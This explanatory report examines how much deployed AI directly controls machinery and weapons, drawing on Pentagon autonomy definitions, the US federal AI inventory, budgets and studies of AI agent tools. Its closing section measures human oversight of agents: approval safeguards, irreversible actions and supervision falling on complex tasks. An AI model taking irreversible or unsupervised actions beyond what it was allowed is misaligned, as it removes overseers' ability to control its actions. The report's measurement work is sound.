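# How far AI systems control physical and military equipment

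## What counts as controlling equipment

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that recognises patterns, makes predictions, writes text or picks among possible actions. In its most familiar uses, the output is information, such as a label on a satellite photograph, a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand or a draft of a letter. In other uses, the output goes to a motor, a valve or a trigger. It is hard to say how much deployed AI moves equipment and how much only informs people, because no census of AI systems appears to exist. Governments, companies and researchers have published partial counts, but they count different things and define "control", "autonomous" and "AI" differently.

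Direct control means that software output moves a machine or fires a weapon without a person approving that particular action. Control is still direct if a person switched the machine on, drew the area it works in and set its limits, as long as nobody approves the individual turn, valve movement or shot. A decision support system sorts data or recommends actions and leaves the action to a person. An officer who accepts every recommendation may add very little in practice, but the system still counts as decision support because nothing happens until the officer acts.

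### The control loop

A machine that responds to its surroundings works in a cycle. For example, when a pump keeps a water tank full, a gauge reads the water level (sensing). A controller calculates from the readings that the level is falling faster than usual (interpretation), selects a higher pump speed (choice of action) and sends the motor more current (actuation). The gauge then reads the new level and the cycle repeats.

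These four steps follow a model by the human factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in which designers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The model was meant to help decide which functions to automate, and how far. A machine's sensing and interpretation can therefore be fully automatic while a person makes every choice, and many military systems work this way.

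An image classifier performs interpretation but none of the steps that follow. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory on systems that act on the physical world, makes the same distinction. It notes that a model may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but be unable to estimate its weight or notice that it is starting to slip. Under the monograph's definition, a system must act through a physical interface and use the result to guide what it does next, so a planner or simulator alone does not qualify.

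A system also doesn't need a robot body to count. One of the team's examples is traffic management software that estimates congestion, changes the signal timings and checks how the traffic responds. Another is a controller, trained by trial and error, for the magnets that shape the plasma in the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion device. "Equipment" therefore includes fixed installations and whole networks, and a count limited to drones, cars and robots will miss a good part of it.

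### A scale from analysis to unsupervised action

The loop describes the functions that software performs, but not who makes the final decision. Engineers have drawn up many scales for that, including the levels of driving automation for cars. A five-step scale is enough to compare weapons, vehicles, power plants and software agents. Suppose a small armed drone is flying over a road when its camera picks up a vehicle.

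1. At the step of analysis, software marks the vehicle on the video and labels it a truck. An operator sees the label and does whatever seems right.
2. At the step of recommendation, software compares the truck with other intelligence, rates it a probable ammunition carrier and proposes an attack. A person decides, and a person flies the drone.
3. With action after approval, software prepares the attack and waits. The operator confirms the target, and the drone flies itself into the truck.
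4. With action under supervision, software picks the truck and starts the attack. The operator watches and has some seconds in which to call it off.
5. With action without supervision, software picks the truck and attacks, and nobody is in a position to stop it, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link.

Analysis and recommendation are decision support, while supervised and unsupervised action are direct control. Action after approval is harder to classify. When an operator approves a drone attack on a truck, a person is in the loop for the choice of target. But the software directly controls the steering over the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance, and makes dozens of small corrections that the operator has not approved. The scale therefore applies to individual actions, and a claim that "the drone is autonomous" is incomplete unless it specifies which action it refers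 to.

The same machine can also be at different steps at different times. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which is action under supervision. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which is action after approval. The system's design and operating procedure imposed this limit, and the drone could apparently have done more.

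Official doctrine may be about to shift the other way, from human approval of AI actions to human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes revised targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing them. The principles describe current practice as a human initiating actions, and envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If commanders applied this change to a drone like the Altius, the number of weapons under direct AI control would rise even if nobody built new ones.

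### The American weapon definitions

The most widely used legal terms for autonomy in weapons come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the current version of which is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ..." The 2012 original used "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no difference.

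An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It still counts as autonomous even though a supervisor can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons as having a human "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons as having a human "out of the loop". On the five-step scale, these three categories correspond to action after approval, action under supervision and action without supervision. The other two steps, analysis and recommendation, have no counterpart because software that only advises is not a weapon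 under the directive.

The match is rough, though, especially for semi-autonomous weapons. Software in such a weapon may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition in, as long as the operator chooses the targets. So a person approves the target without necessarily approving the moment of firing. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, although they may be unsupervised after launch. The directive relies on the crew's tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

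The phrase "specific target group" is also somewhat ambiguous. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security considers a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. If the swarm does so, software is deciding which tanks belonged to the original group, which looks a lot like selecting targets.

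Its scope also affects what gets counted, because it leaves out unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities, mines and anything that is not a weapon system. A supply truck that drives itself across a battlefield is under direct control in the ordinary sense, but it would not appear in any list of autonomous weapons.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should cover the software that directs drones as well as the drones themselves. Such software merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many weapons at once. They say that if it can select targets and launch attacks without an operator, it meets the directive's own test, which software can meet as well as hardware. This seems right for software that does both. But they also say the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions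 can lead to a kill, which is a much looser test. A program that labels photographs can lead to a kill if a pilot acts on the label, so a definition that wide would no longer distinguish advising from acting.

In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by late October, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

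### Uncrewed, automated and learned

A machine can be uncrewed, act by fixed rules, or act on the output of a learned model. None of these properties implies the others, but public discussion tends to conflate them.

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board. According to a CSIS paper, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but this is not the share that AI controls. In the same paper, CSIS reports that a typical strike with one first-person-view drone (which a pilot flies remotely through its camera) takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. In such a strike, people exercise nearly all of the control from a distance.

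Automation is much older than machine learning. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device independently doing a job that a person used to do, a definition that doesn't require learning. Gyroscopic autopilots were holding aircraft level before the First World War ended. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that US warships have carried since about 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile in its automatic mode, because a crew might have only seconds to react. Directive 3000.09 has a provision for this sort of weapon, though it names no specific gun. Operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attack may skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

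From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars. According to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Finding a radar does not require a learned model, because radars emit signals that a seeker can compare with a stored list.

Engineers train a learned model on examples instead of writing out its rules, and the resulting numbers determine how it responds to a new input. This lets a machine pick out a wider range of things, from a radar signal to a half-hidden truck, but makes its behaviour harder to check because nobody can read through the rules in advance. The Shanghai team treats the difference as one of degree, because a fixed regulator and an adaptive system may share the same control principles and differ in the range of conditions they can handle. That is fair as engineering, but anyone compiling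 a count has to choose a cutoff.

The meaning of an official statement can depend on what counts as AI. In response to the Bloomberg report, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The US Navy has had guns that can do this for more than forty years, so the statement seems to be true only if "AI" excludes them. In that case, it covers one kind of software, and we can learn little from it about how much American weaponry can fire without a person approving the shot.

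### What to count

Even with the definitions fixed, a share depends on what is counted. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), from the Arizona radio station KJZZ, covers an October review by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing body. It reports that the Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI. The ten that the auditors looked at included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. If a tenth of all the projects controlled equipment, we would still know little about how much equipment AI controls, because one project might be a program for a single office and another might go into every drone in a fleet.

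An example with invented figures illustrates the problem. An armed force has ten AI projects. Nine of them sort images for analysts. They cost $10 million each, and together they run on 500 workstations for 20 hours a day and sort a million images. The tenth steers attack drones during the last ten seconds of flight. It cost $210 million, and the force has installed it in 20,000 drones, 200 of which attack each day.

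| Unit | Analysis | Direct control | Share under direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Money | $90 million | $210 million | 70% |
| Machines | 500 | 20,000 | 98% |
| Hours of use per day | 10,000 | about 0.6 | 0.006% |
| Decisions per day | 1,000,000 images sorted | 200 attacks steered | 0.02% |

All five answers are correct. Decisions are the hardest unit to define, though they seem the most natural. If the steering software makes 50 corrections a second and each counts as a decision, the daily total rises from 200 to 100,000 and the share from 0.02 percent to about 9 percent. None of these units measures what is at stake, so a mislabelled photograph and a drone that hits the wrong truck each count as one error.

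A more radical response is to give up the general question. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that the label hides which systems people mean. In the military, their example, "AI" covers software that processes intelligence, nominates targets, steers munitions, predicts maintenance and handles paperwork. A criticism that holds for one of these often fails for another. They cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it has many applications. The share of a country's electricity that goes to motors can be measured in kilowatt-hours, but AI has no comparable unit, so it is hard to say what share of it controls equipment.

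Wood and colleagues make an exception for law, where a treaty or statute may need a broad term to define what it covers. Elsewhere, they want people to name the type of system and say whether it advises, recommends or executes. This is close to the five-step scale with the last three steps merged. Merging them loses too much detail for a count, because the dispute is often about whether a person approves a strike, watches it or learns of it afterwards. Their article also leaves out how forces deploy each system, which they acknowledge and attribute to length. A count needs that information, because the Altius would have the same name and technical description whether an operator approved every target or only watched.

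## What government inventories and budgets show

The United States requires its civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and this inventory is probably the closest thing to an official census of AI use. It shows fairly well which agencies use AI but gives a poor picture of what the AI does, and it leaves out the armed forces. Budgets do cover the armed forces, but they only show spending, and much of the money in a drone programme goes to things other than AI.

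### How the federal inventory works

A 2020 executive order started the inventory, and Congress later wrote it into law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to report. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required each agency to submit its entries by December 22, 2025 and post a public version by January 28, 2026. OMB then merged the lists into one file, which came out on April 14, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

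Each inventory entry describes a "use case", a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. Examples include a chatbot, a fraud detector and a rover that steers itself. The rules cover AI inside larger systems as well as standalone programs, and EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) gives a definition of AI that includes physical hardware as well as software. In principle, a learned controller inside a pump or a vehicle therefore belongs on the list. But agencies also list projects in development, pilots and recently retired uses, so an entry doesn't prove that the system is running.

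The inventory instructions exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, and most basic and applied research unless it is meant to develop a tool for the agency. They may also withhold an entry from the public version where the law allows it, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party register rebuilt from OMB's file, counts 24 withheld entries.

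Much ordinary office AI is missing from the individual entries too. OMB lets agencies certify twenty widely used applications, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents, together on a separate form. In an extreme case, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an OMB official says that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. The individual entries therefore omit both weapons and a large amount of routine text work, and it's hard to say which omission would change the share of direct control more.

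Each entry has up to 32 fields, nine of which apply only to high-impact uses that are fully deployed. The general fields include the agency, the topic, the stage of development, the supplier, the problem the AI is meant to solve and whether it handles personal information. None of the 32 fields records whether the software controls equipment or whether a person approves its actions. There are also no fields for cost, number of machines or hours of use, so the inventory can only be used to count entries.

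Three of the fields are indirectly relevant. One asks the agency to describe the system's outputs in its own words. A careful answer might reveal that the output goes to a motor, but estimating the share of systems that control equipment would require reading thousands of answers and judging each one.

Another is the "AI Classification" field, which separates agentic AI, generative AI and other approaches, according to DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*, on an unofficial site about the Department of Homeland Security's entries. The glossary describes agentic systems as able to take actions in the real world with limited human oversight. Software that books a flight fits that description without moving any machine that belongs to the agency, while a vehicle's learned steering controller might be classified as "other". Counting the tools that AI agents have, as the researchers in the next section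 did, comes closer to measuring control of physical equipment.

The last is the "high-impact" label, for uses that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. An entry gets it only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. The label seems to go mostly to systems used in decisions about individuals, although steering software could also meet the test, because its output is the basis for where the vehicle goes. In AI Analytics' register, the Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 high-impact entries and the Department of Justice has 114. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power utility, says it has identified none. The 2024 edition also had a "safety-impacting" label, which covered physical safety and critical infrastructure and came closest to describing equipment, but the 2025 edition merged it into "high-impact".

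For a high-impact use that is fully deployed, the agency must also state whether the system has an appropriate fail-safe. AI Analytics finds that 37 of the 445 entries list an established one and 317 have no answer. These figures may overstate the problem, because the 445 include undeployed projects, for which agencies don't have to answer yet. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that even among deployed high-impact uses, more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information about risk measures.

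### The 2025 count

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 entries, according to both Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and AI Analytics, which got the number from OMB's machine-readable file. Government Executive reports 56 submitting agencies, but Brookings reports 41. The larger figure may include agencies that, like the trade commission, filed only the form for common office tools.

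Their growth figures also differ. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105 percent, from 1,757 entries in 2024. Brookings reports 69 percent, which matches the 2024 total of 2,133 in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). CDO Magazine calls the change "more than double", but 3,611 is only about 1.7 times 2,133. The lower base may be an earlier edition that some agencies had not yet joined. A good part of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. It had started to list research and development projects it had previously left out.

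It is also unclear how many of the 3,611 entries are in operation. AI Analytics lists 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, a total of 3,273, which leaves 338 without a stage. Global Government Forum counts 1,818 uses as deployed or piloted, 338 more than AI Analytics' 1,480. The higher count probably includes every entry without a stage. If all 338 are deployed, 38 percent of the inventory is in regular use; if none are, 29 percent is. Any share of deployed AI should be calculated from 1,378 or 1,040 entries, not from all 3,611.

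The only official breakdown by purpose is the topic area:

| Topic area | Entries | Share of 3,611 |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 758 | 21% |
| Administrative functions | 424 | 12% |
| Information technology | 394 | 11% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 8% |
| Health and medical | 272 | 8% |
| Other | 173 | 5% |
| Service delivery | 150 | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 131 | 4% |
| Procurement and finance | 90 | 2% |
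| Transportation | 79 | 2% |
| Benefits processing | 56 | 2% |
| Cybersecurity | 53 | 1% |
| None of these topics | 746 | 21% |

The counts come from AI Analytics, and the last row is the remainder. FedScoop reports that agencies left the topic blank for a significant portion of entries, which probably accounts for most of the remainder.

The table has no row for direct control. A transportation entry might be software that steers a vehicle or searches crash reports, and an energy entry might be software that adjusts a valve or forecasts demand. Administration, procurement and benefits are presumably almost all paperwork. Science, the largest group, is the hardest to guess because it can include both software that reads telescope images and software that points the telescope. NASA's new reporting also inflated this group.

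The common uses that Global Government Forum lists are text identification, data analytics and pattern recognition, summarisation, predictive modelling and chatbots, all of which analyse data or produce text. This is decent evidence that most civilian federal AI informs people rather than operating machines, but a list of common uses doesn't show what percentage does.

The entries are also uneven. Agencies describe their own systems, and Brookings reports that some offices are unsure what to include and in how much detail. GAO reviewed an earlier edition of the inventories from 23 large civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them update theirs to include required information. The instructions have improved since then, but sloppy entries will still make any count based on their free text less reliable.

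### Classifying some entries

None of OMB's twenty common office applications directly controls vehicles, valves or other machinery. Most sort, search, summarise or draft. At least four can change something outside the model by scheduling meetings, managing social media posts, implementing security controls or booking travel, but they change only records or settings. Unlocking a phone by face recognition is a borderline case because the software releases a lock, though not a physical one. OMB chose these uses because they are widespread and come with commercial office software, so the result shouldn't be generalised to the other entries.

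Those other entries do include direct control. The examples below come from older editions: the Department of Energy's *DOE 2023 AI Use Case Inventory* (2023), the 2024 inventory that NASA describes, and the 2024 Homeland Security inventory as FedScoop reported it. They show how the classification works but are not a sample for estimating shares.

| Entry | What the software does | Classification |
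|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven beamlines (Energy) | Evaluates measurements during experiments on two beamlines and drives the data collection that follows | Direct control |
| "Autonomous Control of Scientific User Facilities" (Energy) | Learns from more than five years of archived data to interpret readings from an accelerator | Unclear |
| AEGIS (NASA) | Collects scientific data by itself during planetary exploration | Direct control |
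| Enhanced AutoNav (NASA) | Navigates for the Perseverance rover on Mars | Direct control |
| Autonomous underwater vehicle (Homeland Security) | Presumably steers itself; the press account gives only the name | Probably direct control |

Names are a weak guide to what a system controls. The Energy entry on user facilities has autonomous control in its title, but its description is mainly about interpreting data, and the project may have aimed to start with interpretation and reach control later. Customs and Border Protection's surveillance towers are a clearer example. HigherGov's *CBP - Autonomous Surveillance Towers*, a listing in a database of government contracts, describes relocatable 33-foot towers with radar and cameras. Software on the tower detects and tracks people or vehicles and alerts agents, who no longer need to watch a screen. The towers are "autonomous" in that they detect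 and track without an operator, but a person decides what to do about an alert, so they count as analysis on the five-step scale.

We can learn little from an inventory entry about how much a system controls. AutoNav, the Perseverance rover's self-driving software, was one of NASA's 18 entries in the 2024 inventory, yet according to NASA, 88 percent of the rover's driving has been autonomous. The rover photographs the ground ahead, finds hazards with an onboard computer and drives around them. Engineers choose its destinations, but they can't approve each turn because the radio signal takes minutes to arrive.

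By contrast, NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI systems remain in research because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. This suggests a general bias in counts that mix stages of development. A project in which a mistake can wreck a machine or kill someone is likely to spend longer in testing than a tool that summarises documents, so control of physical equipment may be more common among planned uses than among working ones. The inventory lists the stage of most entries, so a researcher could check this by classifying the free text.

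### The Pentagon's own count

The Pentagon has counted its AI projects separately, and its inventory listed at least 685 as of April 2021, according to a February 2022 GAO review. The figure is a minimum because the inventory covered only unclassified projects with research or procurement funding. It left out projects funded from the operations and maintenance budget, which probably include some software already in daily use.

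GAO named three main uses of AI for warfighting, which are recognising targets in intelligence and surveillance data, recommending actions to operators on the battlefield (such as which weapon is best placed to respond to a threat), and making uncrewed systems more autonomous. The first two provide analysis and recommendations, and only the third can involve direct control. That control ranges widely, from an uncrewed boat keeping its own course to one choosing what to shoot. One use may have many more projects than another, so the list doesn't show what share of projects involve control. GAO also found that most of the warfighting capabilities were still in development, so the count of 685 projects is a better measure of what the department was trying to build in 2021 than of what its forces could use.

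The more than 300 projects in the auditors' October review are the closest thing to a later figure. The fall from 685 doesn't show that the Pentagon has less AI, because the two counts may well differ in what qualifies as a project and which stages they include, and one large programme can absorb dozens of small ones. The British and Chinese armed forces and NATO do not appear to have published a count that could be compared with the American figures.

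### Counting money

Counting by spending at least gives large programmes more weight than small ones. The Trump administration's requests for fiscal year 2027 include $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government AI infrastructure, so drones make up 54 percent of the combined $99.6 billion. That percentage would be the share going to AI that moves equipment only if all the drone money counted as "control" and all the infrastructure money as "analysis".

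Drone budgets can't be counted wholly as spending on AI control, because many drones are remotely piloted and the money can pay for airframes, motors, cameras and radios that would be the same with no AI on board. The $46 billion for infrastructure doesn't belong wholly to analysis either. Infrastructure in this context usually means data centres, chips and the power to run them, and the same chips can be used to summarise intelligence reports and to train a drone's targeting software.

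Suppose, for illustration, that the infrastructure serves only analysis and that a quarter of the drone money buys drones that steer themselves for at least part of an attack. Direct control then gets $13.4 billion, or 13 percent of the total. If the fraction is three quarters, direct control gets $40.2 billion, or 40 percent. The result depends almost entirely on this fraction, which the two headline figures don't include.

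The budget figures are also requests. Congress decides how much money the Pentagon and other agencies receive, and it can cut an item, add to it or attach conditions. Even after Congress provides the money, the armed forces have to sign contracts and take delivery. The $53.6 billion and the plan for an autonomous warfare command are good evidence of where the administration wants to go, but the dollar figure doesn't measure the drones that units have today.

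A more careful method than relying on the headline figure is to read the published descriptions of research programmes and sort them by purpose, as researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) did for earlier Pentagon budgets. Their totals are too old to use here, but somebody could apply the same method to the 2027 request, with the five-step scale as the categories. The method is weakest for programmes in which AI is only one component, because the reader has to count all of the programme's money, count none of it, or guess at a fraction.

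The guess can matter more than anything else in the calculation. In the invented force of the previous section, nine of the ten projects did analysis, but the drone project took 70 percent of the money. Of its $210 million, $200 million pays for 20,000 drones at $10,000 each, including $500 per drone for the small computer that runs the steering software. The other $10 million pays for writing and testing that software. The $90 million for the nine analysis projects is spent entirely on software.

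| What counts as AI spending | Analysis | Direct control | Share for direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in each project | $90 million | $210 million | 70% |
| Software and the computers on the drones | $90 million | $20 million | 18% |
| Software only | $90 million | $10 million | 10% |

Counting by software alone brings the share back to 10 percent, the same as counting by project. The two match exactly only because every project in the example spends the same amount on software. The other 60 percentage points come from motors, batteries, airframes, warheads and onboard computers. The right row depends on the question. The first is suited to estimating how much military hardware will come under software control, since the software steers the whole drone. The last is better for showing where the programmers' effort goes.

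Budgets record what a government buys in a year, while its inventory of machines builds up over many years. If the invented force bought no drones next year, spent $1 million updating the steering software, and spent the same amount on the analysis projects again, direct control would fall to about 1 percent of spending, even though the force would still have its 20,000 drones. Estimating the stock of equipment from spending requires figures for deliveries, losses and retirements of each type. Losses may be the largest of these in a war in which drones last for one flight.

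### What secrecy leaves out

Classified projects are left out of a project count entirely, as in the Pentagon's 2021 list. A budget total may still include their funding, but without a description that would let anyone categorize it, so CSET's method can't be applied to that money.

The Pentagon's 685 unclassified projects alone could change the share of entries that involve direct control of equipment. Combined with the 3,611 civilian entries, they would make up about 16 percent of the list, so the share would be about 16 percentage points higher if all of them move equipment than if none do. This calculation is crude because the years and units differ, and it leaves out classified projects.

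The secret projects probably include some autonomous weapons. But intelligence agencies also analyse large quantities of images, signals and text, and that work is at least as secret as drone development. Counting the secret projects could therefore raise or lower the share of AI projects that control physical equipment.

Even when a weapon is publicly known, the way it operates may be secret. A government can show a drone at an air show and publish its price without revealing whether the drone can pick a target after losing its radio link. It has good reason to keep this secret, because an enemy who knew when the drone stops needing the link would also know when jamming would not stop it.

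## What the tools given to AI agents show

Government inventories don't record whether an AI system acts on anything. For AI agents, some of that information is public, because many developers publish the tools they write. An AI agent is a language model with tools for reading from and acting on outside systems. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it writes a request that names the tool and gives its inputs, such as a file name and the new contents. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model can therefore move a machine only if one of its tools connects to that machine, directly or through other software.

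### How researchers counted the tools

Many published tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024 for connecting language models to other software. A tool server is a program that offers tools through this standard, usually several for a single application or resource, such as a calendar or a web browser. A server for files might have one tool that reads a file and another that edits it.

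AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* summarises a March 2026 study in which researchers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, collected 177,436 of these tools. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user's bookmark). Adding servers from the Smithery registry gave them 73,338 candidates. They then removed duplicates, unstarred projects and entries that were documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers. They took the tools from each project's written description, so the count reflects what developers say their servers can do.

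The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three categories based on their names, descriptions and inputs. Perception tools gather information, for example by searching the web or querying a database. Reasoning tools plan, calculate or manage the agent's memory. Action tools affect something directly, and their subcategories include running code, operating a computer through its screen, making changes in other software, contacting people and moving physical equipment.

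To check the model's sorting, the researchers had people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning label samples of 100 tools. They agreed with the model on the three main categories 81 percent of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When the main category matched, the subcategory also matched 85 percent of the time, so both labels matched for about 69 percent of tools. This level of agreement is good enough to follow a large shift between perception and action, but not to measure a rare subcategory.

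The action category also includes some tools that change nothing outside the model. Running code counts as action even if the code runs in a sealed-off environment and only calculates an average. Logging in to a website counts too. The share of tools that change something outside the model is therefore probably a bit lower than the share labelled as action.

### More action, most of it digital

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent, though a caption in AISI's summary gives the starting share as 24 percent. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in early 2025 to 14 million a year later, so the starting share is based on far fewer downloads than the recent one.

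However, action tools make up only 36 percent of the 177,436 tools developers have published, compared with 51 percent for perception tools and 13 percent for reasoning tools. They account for a larger share of downloads because the most downloaded servers tend to have many of them. Microsoft's Playwright server, for example, lets an agent open web pages, click buttons and fill in forms.

Most of this action is digital, such as editing a program or submitting a web form, and moves nothing outside the computer. Software development and other IT work account for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of server downloads, and much of the growth in action came from tools for operating browsers and computers. Digital actions can still have serious consequences. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the newer ones handle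 cryptocurrency transfers, which may be impossible to reverse.

The subcategory for moving equipment, "physical extensions", covers robot arms, laboratory tools and robots in open environments. It is the closest match to direct control, and also the kind of rare label for which small errors matter. If the model wrongly put one tool in 200 into this subcategory, it would add almost 900 false entries. The researchers also sorted every tool by the kind of work it supports, which gives a second way to look for physical equipment:

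| Kind of work | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory enforcement and public safety | 3,423 | 1.9% |
| Healthcare | 1,642 | 0.9% |
| Infrastructure design and engineering | 1,450 | 0.8% |
| Transport and logistics | 1,358 | 0.8% |
| Industry and agriculture | 664 | 0.4% |
| Environmental management | 232 | 0.1% |
| Energy | 199 | 0.1% |
| All of these | 8,968 | 5.1% |

Together these areas account for less than 1 percent of tool downloads. Transport, industry and energy, the areas most likely to involve machinery, have 2,221 tools between them, or 1.3 percent. This count includes tools that only read information, since a logistics tool may just look up a parcel. But a tool that moves a laboratory robot would probably be under scientific research, which has another 5 percent of the tools and isn't in the table. Probably at most one or two percent of public agent tools move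 equipment, though this is a guess based on the kinds of work they are used for.

The researchers mention servers for high-stakes work such as navigating drones, managing medication and filing taxes. But they found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for instance, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

### What the download figures leave out

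The 65 percent figure depends on how the researchers weighted the tools. Download records show how often people install a server but not which of its tools they use, so the researchers counted each install as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose server A has nine action tools and one reading tool, and people install it 100 times. Server B has a single reading tool, and people install it 500 times. Server A then adds 900 downloads of action tools and 100 of reading tools, and server B adds 500 of reading tools. Action tools make up 82 percent of the tools (nine of eleven) and 60 percent of the downloads (900 of 1,500), although five in six installs are of server B, which can't change anything.

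Counting calls, meaning each time an agent uses a tool, could give another very different answer. If every install leads to ten calls, and two of the ten calls from each install of server A are actions, then 200 of 6,000 calls are actions, or about 3 percent. An agent that reads 30 files before editing one would produce a similar ratio.

Downloads are also concentrated on a few servers. In the study, 13 servers account for 79 percent of downloads on NPM, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and 13 account for 43 percent on PyPI, the Python equivalent. Relabelling the tools on a few of these servers could noticeably change the overall share. The researchers could match only 3,854 of their 19,388 servers to download records, so the 36 percent and the 65 percent describe different sets of tools.

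Each download records an installation, which may happen automatically whenever a developer starts a new virtual machine. Download records may omit servers that run remotely and connectors that a chatbot company has already approved and stored. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States and 5 percent from China, but these shares may reflect who uses PyPI more than who uses agents.

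Private tools are probably the largest omission when measuring AI's control of machines. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, reports that use of companies' internal tool servers outpaces that of public ones. A factory has little reason to publish a connector to its own pumps, and there is similarly little reason to publish the tools that AI uses in military planning software or industrial control systems. Public tools therefore probably understate AI's physical control more than its office work.

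An agent can also control physical equipment through a general-purpose tool. Many machines, from 3D printers to heating systems, have a web page for changing their settings, which an agent with a browser tool could open and use. The study would record the browser tool as computer use because it classifies tools by type, not by how agents use them. General-purpose tools like this rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, so this gap in the study's coverage is growing.

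Agents are also starting to write tools themselves. The researchers found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of the servers created in January 2025 and 62 percent of those created in February 2026. If agents come to write tools as needed and discard them afterwards, surveys of public repositories will miss them.

### What agents do with their tools

Companies that run language models can see tool calls as well as installs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's programming interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of these calls, compared with 90 percent of server downloads. The two figures cover different groups of users, but they suggest that downloads overrepresent developers.

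About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8 percent, appeared to take irreversible actions.

The 73 percent covers calls with any human involvement that Anthropic counted, including kinds looser than a person approving the call. The company had its own model, Claude, classify each call from its context, and found in manual checks that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. However, the figure can also miss human involvement, since a customer may have people review an agent's work at a later stage that the company can't see.

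Supervision was less common on harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds. Anthropic also cites a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), which found that agents in production tend to be simple and supervised by people.

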